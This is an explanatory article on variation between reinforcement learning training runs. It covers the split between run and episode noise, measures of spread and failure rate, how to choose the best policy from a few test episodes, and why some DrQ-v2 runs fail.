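# Variation between reinforcement learning runs, and choosing the best policy with a few validation episodes

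## Training runs, policies and the two kinds of variation

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action that rates how well things are going, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. In most current work, a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable weights determines the behaviour, and training changes those weights. A well-known weakness of the method is that two training runs that differ only in the random numbers the program uses can produce one controller that works and one that does not. A common response is to train several times, test each result briefly and keep the best. How well this works depends on two kinds of variation, which are easy to confuse because both make scores differ from one test to the next.

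### A cart, a pole and some terms

In a standard reinforcement learning exercise, a pole hangs from a pivot on a cart, which moves along a short track. The controller can only drive the cart left or right. It has to swing the pole upright and then keep it balanced, without letting the cart stray far from the middle of the track. Researchers run the exercise in simulation and on real machines. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) used a physical rig built from ordinary industrial components.

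Many times a second, the agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn, then chooses a push. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps these observations to actions, and it is what a user eventually installs. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to its end or time limit, and the *return* is the total reward collected in one episode. In the simulated tasks that *dm_control* (2020) documents, the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, close to 1 when the system is near its goal. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns lie between 0 and 1,000. A policy that gets the pole up quickly and holds it there might collect 850, since it earns little in the first seconds while the pole is hanging. A policy that keeps spinning the pole collects much less.

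(Many algorithms count later rewards for less than earlier ones while they train. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, treat this discounting as part of the algorithm's internal machinery when the task itself has none, and advise scoring such tasks by the plain sum.)

A *training run* is one complete execution of a learning algorithm. It starts with random weights and more or less random pushes, and on the rig of Lange and colleagues it lasted 500 training episodes. The weights change throughout, so a single run produces a long series of policies. A copy saved along the way is a *checkpoint*. Checkpoints are useful because the last policy of a run need not be its best. Lange and colleagues recall that users of the original 2005 version of their algorithm had to pick out good controllers by hand from a sequence of uneven quality. Some runs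 never produce a good policy. A *failed run* is one whose policy never learns the task at all, rather than learning it somewhat less well.

The *random seed* is the number that fixes the pseudo-random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the exploration noise. Two runs are identically configured if they have the same task, algorithm and settings but different seeds.

### Differences between runs, differences between episodes

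Suppose someone trains ten cart-pole policies, each with a different seed, and tests each policy for one episode. The ten returns will differ for two reasons.

The first kind of variation is between the policies themselves. Patterson and colleagues compare its causes to nature and nurture. Two agents start with different random weights, then have different experiences because their early actions differ and because the environment may contain chance events. An agent generates its own training data, so an early difference in behaviour changes what it can learn next. Each trained policy has its own *true performance*, which is its expected return, the average over an unlimited number of episodes. The *between-run spread* is how much true performance differs among policies from identically configured runs.

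The second reason is *episode noise*, the variation in return from one episode to the next when the same policy is run with its weights frozen. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) lists its possible sources: a starting state that varies, an environment in which the same action can lead to different outcomes, imperfect sensors, imperfect motors, and noise in the reward signal. Some policies also choose their actions partly at random. If none of this is present, which is rare outside simulation, every episode of a given policy has the same return, and one test episode is enough to measure it.

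*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) makes the same separation, with one group of metrics for variation across training runs and another for variation across repeated trials of a fixed policy. It also measures how performance varies over time within a single run. This variation is why two checkpoints from one run can differ as much as they do. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) divides the total variation into four layers: task, configuration, training seed and evaluation episode. When the task and configuration are fixed, only variation from the training seed and evaluation episode remains.

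True performance is an average, which isn't enough information for some uses. Flageat and colleagues imagine a robot cook that makes a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%, and a second robot that makes a decent breakfast every day. The two can have the same expected return, though most people would prefer the second. For people with that preference, Flageat and colleagues recommend scoring each policy by its average return minus a penalty for how much its returns vary. The separation between runs and episodes applies to this score in the same way.

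### The two-part model

Write the return of the policy from run i in its j-th test episode as

Xᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean, the average true performance of all the policies that this algorithm, with these settings, could produce on this task. The run effect aᵢ is the amount by which the policy from run i is truly better or worse than that, so its true performance is μ + aᵢ. The episode effect eᵢⱼ is the luck of one episode, and it averages to zero for any given policy. Call the variance of the run effects B, for between runs, and the variance of the episode effects W, for within one policy. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean; its square root is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the return.)

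Now draw a run at random, test its policy for m episodes and take the mean. That mean differs from μ by the run effect plus the average of m episode effects. Squaring the difference and averaging over everything that could have happened gives three pieces. The square of the run effect contributes B. The square of the averaged episode effects contributes W/m, because averaging m independent quantities divides their variance by m. The cross term, which multiplies one effect by the other, vanishes, since the episode effects average to zero whichever policy was drawn. So

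variance of the m-episode mean = B + W/m

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, derive a general formula for the variance of an average over R runs with m episodes each: B/R + W/(R × m).

Only the second term contains m. To illustrate with invented numbers for the cart-pole, suppose the true performances have a standard deviation of 100 points, so B = 10,000, and single episodes of one policy have a standard deviation of 200, so W = 40,000.

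| Test episodes (m) | B + W/m | Typical distance of the measured mean from μ | Typical distance from that policy's own true performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 224 | 200 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 141 | 100 |
| 16 | 12,500 | 112 | 50 |
| 100 | 10,400 | 102 | 20 |

The third column levels off just above 100, however many test episodes are added. Testing one policy for a hundred episodes measures that policy's performance very precisely, but it gives almost no better an estimate of the algorithm's performance than sixteen episodes did. Dividing the same hundred episodes among ten policies, ten episodes each, reduces the variance of the overall average to 1,400, a standard deviation of about 37. This takes nine more training runs, and in most applications a training run requires far more resources than a test episode.

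More runs improve the estimate of μ but do not change B, so an eleventh policy is as likely to be poor as the first was.

The derivation requires runs to be independent of each other, and episodes to be independent once the policy is fixed. The second condition can fail on real equipment. On the cart-pole rig of Lange and colleagues, each training episode after the first started where the previous one had ended, unless the cart had hit the end of the track. If a user tests policies in that way, a bad finish in one episode can give the next a bad start, and ten episodes may then carry less information than ten independent ones. True performance does not have to follow a bell curve across policies. The formula still holds if nine policies in ten have a true performance of 900 and the tenth fails completely and scores 0. In that case μ is 810, although no policy performs at that level, and the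 standard deviation between runs is 270.

W is an average over policies, so it doesn't show how much episode noise differs between them. A policy that never lifts the pole has little episode noise because it scores close to zero every time, while one that catches the pole on half its attempts has a lot. The number of episodes that is enough for one policy can therefore be too few for another.

### Judging an algorithm and judging a policy

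The last two columns of the table are for different questions. One is how good the algorithm is, which depends on the whole distribution of policies it could produce, including the mean μ, the spread, and how often the algorithm fails. The other is how good the policy about to go into service is, which is μ + aᵢ for one particular i.

Patterson and colleagues distinguish agents from algorithms with an analogy from animal research. An agent is like one rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed is like a strain of rat. Watching one rat is not enough to describe the strain, but someone who needs only one rat that runs mazes well has no particular interest in the strain.

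If five runs produced policies with true performances of 900, 880, 870, 300 and 20, a user who could see these numbers would install the first policy and delete the rest. This does no harm, because the deleted policies will never control anything and the user only has to defend claims about the one that was kept. *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2022) similarly suggests that, for robots, the best performer might be picked from policies trained with different seeds. In practice the user sees only noisy test scores, and choosing by them introduces an error that depends on the number of runs and episodes.

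A scientist who reports from the same five runs that the algorithm scores 900, however, is predicting what someone else will get with another seed, and the expected result, going by these five, is 594. The two poor runs are evidence about the algorithm, so leaving them out without saying so makes the claim false. Animal researchers sometimes exclude poorly performing animals, as Patterson and colleagues note, but they can point to known genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge to justify removing a bad run.

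A scientist may evaluate the whole procedure, including the selection. Training five times, testing each policy for ten episodes and keeping the best is a method with its own distribution of outcomes. A scientist can legitimately compare it with other methods if the description includes the selection and the other methods get the same number of attempts.

The user's freedom to discard bad runs is also limited, because it assumes that training happens somewhere harmless, usually in a simulator. If the agent learns on a real machine while the machine is in use, bad runs have already affected the machine's work by the time anyone discards them. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, have this setting in mind, so they define the performance of a run as the average return over all the episodes of training. That is a sensible measure of how well the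 agent performed while learning, but it differs from the true performance of the final policy. A run that learned late but ended well would score poorly on it despite producing a good policy. A company that trains a new controller for each of two hundred buildings, with no budget for repeats, also faces the scientist's question, because it will install whatever each run produces.

### What a seed controls

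A computer's random numbers come from a formula that turns the seed into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. In a cart-pole run, the sequence typically decides the initial weights, the exploratory pushes and the order in which the program revisits stored experience. It may not decide the simulator's starting states, because many programs seed the simulator separately. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which trains robot-arm policies on recorded human demonstrations, the seed sets the initial weights of policies trained from scratch, but for policies that start from an already trained network it affects only sampling order and noise. Runs with five seeds can therefore include rather different amounts of variation from one project to another.

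If everything else in the computation is deterministic, the seed determines the outcome of a training run. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) describes a robot simulator in which the learner and the physics advance in strict alternation. Training runs repeated in separate processes with the same seed produced identical weights at every saved checkpoint, while no two runs with different seeds matched.

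Most set-ups fall short of this, often because they use graphics processors. These carry out many operations at once, in an order that can depend on what else the hardware is doing. Computer arithmetic rounds, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes how these small differences grow over thousands of simulated environments until two runs with the same seed diverge, and warns that results from its simulator are not perfectly reproducible on another system.

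Fixing the seed controls even less of the variation on a physical machine. The seed can determine which exploratory push the program requests at step 40, but not the friction, a late sensor reading, or the pole's exact position at the start of an episode. On Lange and colleagues' rig, a command took about a tenth of a second, or two full control cycles, to show any effect, and the motor controller had internal states that the learning program could not observe. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports ten repeats of one training run on a real robot, all with the same seed. The first seven learning curves stayed close together, but the last three drifted away, perhaps because of delayed sensor readings. In the manufacturer's simulator, the repeats stayed close to one another.

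The practical way to keep a good policy is to save its weights. The seed only determines which sequence of random numbers the program used, and the same seed can lead to a different policy on another computer or after a small change to the code.

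## Measuring how far apart training runs end up

In the two-part model, B is the variance in true performance among policies from identically configured training runs. Estimating B takes many runs, but much of the early evidence came from groups of five or ten.

### Early evidence from small groups of runs

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, used an algorithm called TRPO to train ten controllers for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed between runs. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms, and a t-test for a difference in means gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

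The t of −9.09 and the p of 0.0016 are both averages over many points along training, which is why they don't match. A single t of −9.09 from ten runs would give a p of about 0.00002. The choice of groups is a bigger problem. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and one of them puts the five best runs in one group and the five worst in the other. If the ten scores come from a bell curve, that division typically gives a t of about 4 and a p below 0.005, even though the groups differ only by luck. With a random division, a single test would reach p = 0.0016 only about once in 600 attempts. The experiment therefore shows that an average of five runs can be badly misleading, but not how often it is. A t as large as 9 also suggests that the ten runs formed two clusters and that the division roughly followed the gap between them.

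Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, compared finished policies instead of learning curves. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games, with ten seeds each, and had every finished policy play 100 games. In one set, the ten policies had almost the same distribution of scores, so testing each on a few games would have made episode noise look like differences between seeds. In Space Invaders, the combined scores of the ten policies had two peaks. In Q\*bert, the scores of individual policies trained with A2C (advantage actor-critic) had two peaks, and the policies hardly ever scored the mean of 2,425.

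### A hundred runs per task

Ten runs are too few to show the shape of a distribution or to count rare failures. Tanaka and Mahmood trained 100 policies for every combination of algorithm and task they studied. Their largest comparison covers 59 simulated control tasks, of which 11 use the MuJoCo physics simulator and 48 come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where returns lie between 0 and 1,000. They ran two widely used algorithms on all 59 tasks. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns from freshly gathered experience and limits how far each update can move the policy, while SAC (soft actor-critic) stores and reuses old experience. On the 48 Control Suite tasks, they also ran TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the task and use it to plan a few steps ahead. On five Atari games, they compared DQN (deep Q-network), which learns to estimate the value of each possible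 action, with Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN.

To compare spreads across tasks, Tanaka and Mahmood propose the *min-max IPR-90*, where IPR stands for inter-percentile range. Line up the runs on a task from worst to best, take the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and divide it by the task's score range:

min-max IPR-90 = 100% × (U₉₅ − U₅) / (M − m)

Here U₅ and U₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles, and m and M are the lowest and highest possible scores. Leaving out the top and bottom 5% of runs keeps a single extreme run from determining the result. On walker-stand, where a simulated two-legged figure has to stand upright, the learning curves that Tanaka and Mahmood plot for PPO range from a return of about 200 to about 900, a gap of about 70% of the scale.

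The MuJoCo tasks have no simple limits on return, so for these Tanaka and Mahmood set m and M to the lowest and highest returns in any of their experiments. One very poor run of any algorithm can widen this range and make every percentage on the task smaller. This does not affect the averages for PPO, SAC and the two TD-MPC algorithms, which come only from the Control Suite.

| Algorithm | Steps per run | IPR-90, 21 tasks, whole of training | IPR-90, 21 tasks, last 100,000 steps | IPR-90, all 48 tasks, whole / last steps | Tasks (of 48) with the 95th percentile run under 200 |
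|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29.3% | 33.4% | 14.4% / 18.2% | 26 |
| SAC | 1 million | 19.9% | 25.3% | 10.4% / 14.8% | 24 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 9.5% / 11.4% | 17 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18.2% | 17.5% | 12.2% / 15.3% | 19 |

The headline averages, from 29% for PPO down to 12% for TD-MPC, cover only 21 of the 48 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood left out the other 27 because the 95th percentile run of at least one algorithm scored under 200 on them. When nearly every run fails, the scores are similar, so including such tasks would make a failing algorithm look consistent.

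The average spread depends heavily on which tasks are included. Every Control Suite task has the same scale, so subtracting the average 5th percentile from the average 95th gives the average spread over all 48 tasks. For PPO this is 14%, half the headline figure, which omits 27 of the tasks. PPO's runs must therefore be only about 3% apart on those 27 tasks, and on 26 of them even its 95th percentile run scored under 200. TD-MPC has the smallest spread with or without the omitted tasks, but SAC and TD-MPC2 swap ranks.

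The last column matters to anyone who plans to train several times and keep the best policy. If the 95th percentile run scores under 200, at least 95% of runs do, and a few more attempts will probably fail too. This happened on 17 of 48 tasks (35%) for TD-MPC and on more than half for PPO. These tasks may still be learnable. Most of the runs were fairly short, and the score averages over all of training, so a run that learned late can score under 200 and still end with a decent policy.

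On the Atari games, the average min-max IPR-90 was 17% for DQN and 14% for Rainbow. Rainbow was clearly better despite this spread. Averaged over the five games, its 5th percentile run reached 49% of the scale, while DQN's 95th percentile run reached only 28%. A comparison needs more runs when the spread is large relative to the difference between the algorithms, and here the difference was very large.

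For a benchmark outside reinforcement learning, Tanaka and Mahmood trained 100 networks on each of three standard image tasks: recognizing handwritten digits, classifying small photographs and finding objects in pictures. The min-max IPR-90 was at most 5%, and no run collapsed. They adopted 5% as a reasonable target for reinforcement learning, which none of the four control algorithms meets on average. The contrast is informative, but the target is only a rule of thumb, because three mature image tasks scored on a different kind of scale can't establish how much variation is acceptable in a robot or a heating system.

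### Training averages and final policies

Tanaka and Mahmood's main scores are averages over the whole of training, which can differ widely from the quality of the final policies. Suppose two runs score nothing until they suddenly learn the task, then score 900 points for the rest of training. If one learns it a tenth of the way through and the other halfway through, their training averages are 810 and 450, a gap of 36% of the scale, even though their final policies are equally good. Conversely, a run that collapses shortly before the end keeps a high average even though its last checkpoint is useless.

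The figures for the last 100,000 steps are closer to the between-run spread that matters for selection. A Control Suite episode lasts 1,000 steps, so each run's score in this window averages about 100 episodes. Averaging cuts the variance from episode noise to about a hundredth of its single-episode value, so most of the remaining spread comes from differences between policies. The scores don't exactly match true performance, because the agent is still learning and exploring during those episodes.

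By this measure, the spread is larger for PPO and SAC, at 33% and 25%, and slightly smaller for the two TD-MPC algorithms. On Atari, where the final window is 500,000 steps, the spread rises to 24% for DQN and 21% for Rainbow. The policies are still far apart when training stops, so most of the variation does not come from some runs learning later than others and then catching up.

### Why the standard deviation can mislead

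Many studies describe the spread by a standard deviation, often as a band of one standard deviation on either side of the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, this band contains about two thirds of the runs, and the mean and standard deviation determine the whole distribution. But the scores often don't follow a bell curve. Tanaka and Mahmood sorted the PPO and SAC distributions by eye into three shapes: roughly bell-shaped, lopsided with a long tail, and two-peaked. They also applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a sample could plausibly come from a bell curve. About 32% of the distributions passed, compared with the 95% or so expected at the significance level they used if all the distributions had been bell curves.

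The scores of PPO runs on pendulum-swingup, in which the agent must swing up a hanging pendulum and hold it upright, have two clear peaks. About 30% of the runs failed, with scores near zero. These scores fall below the band of one standard deviation around the mean.

This can happen on tasks other than the pendulum. Suppose a fraction p of runs fail and score 0, while the rest all score h. The mean is (1 − p)h and the standard deviation is h√(p(1 − p)). The lower edge of the band, which is the mean minus the standard deviation, is above zero whenever p is less than one half. In this simple case, any minority of failed runs, even 49%, lies outside the band. The top of the band can be just as misleading. In the earlier example of nine policies worth 900 and a tenth worth 0, the band runs from 540 to 1,080, although the maximum score is 1,000.

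Some of Tanaka and Mahmood's criticism applies more to this band than to the standard deviation itself. A band meant to cover two thirds of the runs will look narrow next to a range that covers 90% of them. The more serious problem is that a reader who sees only a mean and a standard deviation can't tell whether all the policies are mediocre or most are good and some are worthless. These situations call for different actions, because in the second a short test of each policy will easily identify the worthless ones.

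A related mistake is to read a standard error or a confidence interval as a measure of spread. Both describe uncertainty about an average, so they shrink with more runs.

Averaging learning curves creates a similar problem. If some runs learn the pendulum task and others never do, the mean curve rises to a level in between, where there may be no runs. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest plotting every run and highlighting the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so that each highlighted curve shows an actual run.

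### Measuring the worst runs

Chan and colleagues had already argued against the standard deviation on the ground that training results are often two-peaked, with some runs near their starting level and others near the final one. They use two measures across runs. *Dispersion* is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which they calculate after smoothing out the rapid ups and downs within each learning curve. *Risk* is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a quantity from finance. For a chosen fraction α of the runs, it is the average final performance of the worst α:

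CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ the α-quantile of X]

With 30 runs and α = 0.1, this is simply the average of the three worst.

The measures can give completely different results for the same runs. The following table applies them to four invented sets of 100 policies on a task with scores from 0 to 1,000. In the first set, true performance follows a bell curve. In the other three, each policy scores 850, or 0 if its run failed.

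| Set of 100 policies | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | Min-max IPR-90 | Mean of the worst 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 800 | 800 | 50 | 67 | 16% | 712 |
| 4 failed runs | 816 | 167 | 0 | 0% | 510 |
| 20 failed runs | 680 | 340 | 0 | 85% | 0 |
| 30 failed runs | 595 | 390 | 850 | 85% | 0 |

Failures don't affect the interquartile range until they make up a quarter of the runs. They affect the min-max IPR-90 from about 5%, so an algorithm with 4 failures in 100 runs would still score as perfectly consistent. Even one failure changes the average of the worst tenth of runs, but that average doesn't measure how widely the other runs differ. If failures are the main concern, the best measure is the number of failures.

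Tanaka and Mahmood divide the spread by the task's score range, while Chan and colleagues divide it by the range the algorithm itself covered, from its starting performance to its 95th percentile. An algorithm that never scores above 100 out of 1,000 can't have a large spread relative to the task's range, but it may have one relative to its own. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

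Chan and colleagues tested their measures by running five algorithms on simulated robot tasks, 30 times per task, and by analysing existing data for four variants of DQN on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. SAC and a similar algorithm, TD3, had about the same median performance on the robot tasks, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. On Atari, Rainbow had a better median than IQN but did worse on many reliability measures. A ranking by typical score can therefore differ from a ranking by consistency. The Atari data are weak evidence about rare failures, however, because the worst tenth of five runs is less than one run.

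The accuracy of the min-max IPR-90 also depends on the number of runs, as Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge. Their formula for the sampling error of a percentile implies that, with 100 runs drawn from a bell curve, the estimated 5th percentile is typically off by about 0.2 standard deviations. With five runs, no run lies between the 5th percentile and the worst run, so the measure is roughly the gap between the best and worst runs.

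### Reading a gap between the best and worst runs

The gap between the best and worst seeds' scores, such as 900 and 400, is easy to understand, and people often quote it by itself. It is hard to interpret without the number of runs, because each additional run is another chance of an extreme result.

If scores follow a bell curve, we can calculate the expected gap between the highest and lowest. Consider the case of n independent scores from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score equals x when one score is at x and the other n − 1 are below it, so the highest score has probability density nφ(x)Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where φ is the density of the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability of a score below x. Multiplying this density by x and integrating gives the expected maximum. By symmetry, the expected minimum is equally far below the mean, so the expected range is twice the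 expected maximum. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives this integral and a few lines of code to evaluate it. Quality engineers have long used these expected ranges, which appear in Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*, and a table from the University of Washington lists the expected maximum for up to 39 scores.

| Number of runs | Expected gap between best and worst, in standard deviations | Expected distance of the best above the mean, in standard deviations |
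|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 1.54 |
| 40 | 4.32 | 2.16 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 2.51 |

A range, or gap between the best and worst runs, of 500 points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 215. The same range among forty runs of another algorithm suggests about 116, so the second algorithm is nearly twice as consistent. The expected range grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of runs, according to *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025). That paper also notes that the range is statistically inferior to other measures of variation but is still used in factory control charts because it is easy to compute.

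With few runs, the gap is also quite unpredictable. For five runs, its standard deviation is 0.86 times that of the scores, according to Minitab's table, so gaps anywhere between 1.5 and 3.2 standard deviations of the scores are unremarkable. Even if two algorithms are equally consistent, one can easily show twice the gap of the other after five runs each.

Episode noise widens the gap further. People usually compare scores averaged over a few test episodes, and the variance of these averages is B + W/m. In the earlier cart-pole example, single episodes of one policy had a standard deviation of 200 points. If ten equally good policies were each tested on four episodes, their averages would have a standard deviation of 100, and the highest average would typically exceed the lowest by about 308 points. If true performance also varied with a standard deviation of 100, the expected gap would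 be 435. A gap of 300 or 400 points is therefore weak evidence that the policies differ at all, unless one knows how many episodes went into each score.

The table is only a rough guide when scores have two peaks. In the earlier invented example, an algorithm's runs fail 30% of the time and otherwise produce a policy worth 850. Five runs have an 83% chance of including at least one success and one failure, in which case the gap between best and worst is 850. Ten runs raise the chance to 97%, but more runs can't widen the gap. The table also badly overestimates the benefit of keeping the best of several runs. With a mean of 595 and a standard deviation of 390, it gives an expected maximum of almost 1,200 for ten runs, which is impossible on this task. The actual best is 850, about two thirds of a standard deviation above the mean.

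### Large and small spreads elsewhere

The spread depends on the task and the implementation as well as the algorithm. Mecanna, Loisy and Eloy (2025), in *A critical assessment of reinforcement learning methods for microswimmer navigation*, trained a simulated microscopic swimmer that could sense only how the flow changed around it to travel upward through moving water. They tested three algorithms in three kinds of flow, with ten seeds each and a million training episodes per run. Q-learning, an older method that stores its estimates in a table, varied most. In two of the three flows, one run beat all the others, which Mecanna and colleagues attribute to a lucky seed. With A2C, one run in the simplest flow learned nothing. PPO reached nearly the same performance every time.

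The same algorithm, PPO, had the largest spread of the four control algorithms in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, but under very different conditions. The swimmer receives only two or three numbers as input. Mecanna and colleagues also tuned the settings by hand and gathered experience from several copies of the simulation at once, whereas Tanaka and Mahmood used one set of PPO settings for all 59 tasks and a single copy of the simulation. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most, but a published figure for the spread of PPO is a poor guide to the spread in a new project.

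Selecting the best agent can also hide the spread between runs. For each algorithm, Mecanna and colleagues report a final score only for the agent that performed best at any point in any of the ten trials. In turbulent flow, the best Q-learning agent travelled 1.17 times as far as a swimmer that always heads upward, and the best PPO agent 1.51 times as far. A single PPO run would give another user about the same result, but the Q-learning result came from the one lucky trial, so the comparison understates PPO's advantage for anyone who trains only once.

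The spread between runs can also be small on simulated robots. Haridevan and colleagues used five different seeds to train an agent to hover in their simulator, which can repeat a training run exactly. The final returns averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7% of the mean. Every policy was tested on the same episodes, so differences between test episodes didn't add to the spread. If returns follow a bell curve with this standard deviation, the best and worst of five runs would typically differ by about 3 points.

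The smallest differences come from *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, so an early difference between two runs can't change the data they learn from. In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) trained policies for a real robot arm to reach, slide, lift and place objects. They used one seed for the main experiments, then retrained the most important agents with two more, testing each policy for 12 episodes. They report that about 60% of the agents changed score by less than 1%, about 90% by less than 2%, and the largest change was 6%.

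These percentages make the seeds look more alike than they were, because each one compares the original seed's score with a three-seed average that includes it. One agent on the sliding task scored 0.655, 0.602 and 0.629 with its three seeds. The original seed's 0.629 equaled the average, so the reported change is 0%, although the best and worst seeds were about 8% apart. In another case, one of the new training runs diverged, and the average covers only the other two.

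But even the 8% gap may not reflect a real difference between the policies. This agent's scores varied by roughly 0.16 from episode to episode, so a 12-episode average has a standard error of about 0.045. Three equally good policies, tested on independent episodes, would typically show a gap of almost 0.08 between the highest and lowest average, more than the 0.053 that Zhou and colleagues measured. The experiment is good evidence that seeds made no dramatic difference for most of these agents, but we can't tell from it how small the true spread was.

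The choice of agents and the scoring also made small differences more likely. Zhou and colleagues retrained mainly agents that had performed best or second best, which left out many unstable configurations. They scored an episode by the highest reward the robot reached at any moment, so a policy that got to the goal slowly or failed to stay there could score as well as a better one.

*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports similarly small differences for simulated offline agents that learn to reach specified goals. For four algorithms in four environments, the average variance in success rate between seeds ranged from 0.0025 to 0.0043. Because variance is in squared units, these figures correspond to standard deviations of about 5 to 7 percentage points, so two seeds with the same settings could easily have success rates of 60% and 68%. The figures are averages over many configurations, good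 and bad. For two of the four algorithms, the more successful configurations often varied more between seeds, so the average can understate the spread for the configurations a user would choose.

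## Finding out why some runs fail and narrowing the gap in training

When an agent collects its own training data, a feedback loop between the policy and the data can turn a small early difference between runs into a large one. The loop doesn't explain why a particular run fails, so finding the cause requires examining the failed runs. In one well-documented case, the cause was a flaw in the network that a few lines of code fixed.

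### How an early difference can grow

With a fixed dataset, such as a set of pictures for an image classifier, an early mistake does not change the data that come next. When an agent gathers its own data, it does, and the formula for the agent's objective shows why. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the expected return as

J(θ) = E[G(τ)], with τ drawn from p_θ(τ)

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, τ for the complete record of an episode, and G(τ) for its return. The probability of a particular record is

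p_θ(τ) = ρ₀(s₀) × ∏ π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability of the starting state s₀, multiplied at every step by the probability that the policy chooses action aₜ and the probability that the environment then moves to state sₜ₊₁. Because the weights θ determine the action probabilities, changing them also changes which states the agent visits, and so what it can learn from next.

In the third episode of one cart-pole run, the agent's random pushes might happen to swing the pole most of the way up and earn some reward. The next update makes those pushes more likely, so the pole is near the top more often in the following episodes and the agent can practise balancing it. In a run with a different seed, the pushes might cancel out, leaving the pole hanging and the agent with almost no reward. Its updates then have little to reinforce, so its next episodes look much the same.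 After fifty episodes, the two agents are learning from very different data.

The loop can also close a gap between runs. If the second agent finally gets the pole up in episode 80, it starts collecting the same kind of data as the first, and the two may finish equally good. This depends largely on whether a poor policy still collects data it can learn from. *DrM* (2023), which trains simulated robots from images, describes a failed run in which the agent stopped moving and never discovered useful motions. In a successful run, the agent kept exploring and learned the skill.

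A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so an update on a small batch of experience also changes its outputs for states outside the batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls these unintended changes churn and analyses how they build on each other. Changes in the value estimates alter the policy, which then changes the values that the network has to estimate.

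### Diagnosing an agent that sometimes fails

In 2021, Bjorck and colleagues studied failed runs of DrQ-v2 in detail. DrQ-v2 is old now, but it was then one of the best agents for controlling simulated robots from camera images. Its two main parts are the *actor*, which is the policy that turns images into actions such as joint forces, and the *critic*, which estimates the return that will follow an action. Training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate.

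They chose the five Control Suite tasks with the largest spread relative to the mean, trained 40 agents on each for 1,000 episodes, and scored every agent over ten test episodes. On the walker task, where a two-legged figure has to walk, several runs made no progress in the first 500 episodes, and most of these made none in the next 500. The other runs ended with similar scores. The mean score was 769 and the standard deviation 350, about the same as if 7 of the 40 runs had scored 0 and the other 33 had scored 930. Nearly all of the spread on this task therefore came from a few failed runs.

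Bjorck and colleagues tested whether a run's starting point determines how well it does. For each task, they prepared ten combinations of initial weights and first experience, and started two runs from each combination with all other randomness independent. If the starting point decided the outcome, a good run would usually be paired with another good run, but the correlation between paired runs was close to zero. With only ten pairs per task, the standard error is about 0.33, so a modest influence could have gone unnoticed. Still, there is no sign that some initial weights are good and others bad, so training again from the initial weights of a successful run is unlikely to help.

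Bjorck and colleagues tested whether walking demands such exact movements that only a lucky agent finds them. They took ten good walking policies and replaced a growing share of their actions with random ones. The average reward fell gradually instead of collapsing, and the other tasks gave similar results.

Poor image processing could also trap a run, since an agent that extracts little from its images can't act well and so sees little worth learning from. Bjorck and colleagues gave new agents the image-processing layers of an above-average run, taken halfway through training. In separate experiments, they added a training signal that improves these layers early on. Across two versions of each idea, the standard deviation on walker ranged from 374 to 429, no better than before.

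The last possible cause they considered was the test itself. The table below shows their estimates of the variance between runs (B) and from episode to episode (W). The final column, calculated from these, shows how much of the variance in a ten-episode score comes from episode noise, as the fraction (W/10) / (B + W/10).

| Task | B | W | Share of episode noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 80,003 | 1,922 | under 1% |
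| Hopper hop | 9,774 | 451 | under 1% |
| Acrobot swingup | 5,711 | 11,183 | 16% |
| Finger turn hard | 55,216 | 143,763 | 21% |
| Reacher hard | 35,232 | 176,212 | 33% |

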